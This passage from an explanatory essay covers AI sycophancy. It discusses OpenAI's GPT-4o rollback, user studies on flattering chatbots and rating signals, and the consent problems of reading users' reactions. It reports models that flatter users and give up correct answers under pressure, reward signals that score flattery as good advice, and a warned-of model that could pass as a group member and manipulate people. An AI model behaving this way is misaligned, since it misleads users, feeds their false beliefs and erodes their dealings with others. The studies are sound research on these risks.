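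OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. It then said it would add tests for sycophancy, invite volunteers to try some models early, and block launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

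### How much flattery do people want?

OpenAI's A/B result was probably not a fluke. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, two of them first released in 2025, with 2,405 people. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Across the experiments, people rated endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality.

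However, the experiments had no neutral version, so people may have been penalizing disapproval rather than rewarding flattery. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared an ordinary model with one told to put accuracy first and two told to be more or less sycophantic. About 400 people discussed policy questions or improved their emails with one of the four. Participants rated the accuracy-first model less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate either sycophantic model significantly higher than the ordinary one.

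The ordinary model was already quite agreeable. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, it answered correctly 60% of the time, compared with 82% for the accuracy-first model and 9% for the most sycophantic. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, found that trust rose with mild support and fell when the support became flattery. A model trained for approval may therefore learn to agree mildly, which is harder to notice than the gushing praise that some users find annoying.

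Naveed and Fain also mention an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a quality they want from AI. This may be consistent with the low ratings for the accuracy-first model, because survey respondents described what AI should be like in general, whereas the ratings also reflect how it felt to be corrected.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, examined conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had chosen to rate. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways they often regretted. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal harm only if the user has noticed it.

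Ratings can still be useful for training. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not change the rate of such distortion much, so a reward model need not be as biased as raw ratings.

Waiting longer before asking people might not help either. In a three-week experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), people with a sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it and kept rating its conversations as more helpful than people with a neutral one did. But they were slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). A measure of long-term satisfaction with the chatbot would have favoured the sycophantic one without detecting this effect.

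### Signals from a chat and signals from a body

A chatbot that handles only text cannot see someone frown or step back. It can learn from users' ratings, which are stated preferences, and from their behaviour, such as rephrasing a question or leaving.

| Reaction to a chatbot | What it might mean | Nearest equivalent with a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | the answer was good, or it was pleasing | pressing a button for "comfortable" |
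| Rephrasing the question | the answer missed the point, or the person has thought of a better question | repeating a command |
| Leaving | the person got what she needed, gave up or had to catch a train | walking away |
| No visible reaction | contentment, politeness or indifference | standing still |

A robot can learn more from a person stepping back than from any of these reactions. The step back happens while the robot is approaching, and it suggests both what to change and in which direction. When someone leaves a chat after a long answer, the system can't tell whether the answer was too long, too blunt or wrong. A text system has the advantage that people can easily tell it what was wrong, and it can ask.

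Both kinds of system can mistake a reaction for approval. Robovie's reward function scored an alarmed stare as comfort, and a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can score flattery as good advice. Both can also miss discomfort in people who don't visibly react, like the participants who reported discomfort on a slider but kept writing.

Reactions are still worth using because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to put in a questionnaire, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer could use them to decide which conversations to examine, without rewarding the model for every thumbs-up. If many people leave after a certain kind of answer, she could randomly give some users a shorter version and others a franker one, then later ask both groups whether the advice had worked. She would then learn what was wrong with the answer as well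 as whether people liked it.

### Reading reactions without permission

People who press thumbs-down know they are giving feedback, but those who rephrase a question or close the window may not know that anyone is recording it. Even fewer would expect a chatbot to analyse their tone of voice or facial expression.

A developer who tells users that she is studying their reactions should expect some of those reactions to become less natural, just as people let others come closer once they know that a study is about personal space. In *Don't Look, But I Know You Do*, Song, Lee and colleagues (2026) surveyed 245 people in Korea who shared chatbot accounts and interviewed 36. Users knew that others on the account could read their conversations, and they changed their behavior because of it. They were thinking of friends, relatives and colleagues, though, and people may worry less about a company.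 Monitoring users secretly would give the developer more natural data, but it would deny them the choice of whether to be monitored.

Song and colleagues also note that a user of a shared account may have to break the rule against reading one another's chats in order to check whether the others are following it. A model that tried to learn what a group considers private from its members' reactions would likewise have to read their private messages.

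When one member adds the model to a group chat, it also learns from the silences and rebukes of people who never chose to use it, so the consent of the member who added it is not enough. Jacniacki and Bilski warn that a model good at learning from such reactions could pass as an ordinary member, manipulate people more effectively, or pick up a group's cruelty as well as its norms. They recommend disclosure and controls on where such models are used.

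The visitor in the hospital corridor has not agreed to anything either. A robot can stop when she steps back, and it doesn't need to keep a recording to do so. If its developers want to use her reaction to train other robots, they should ask her first.
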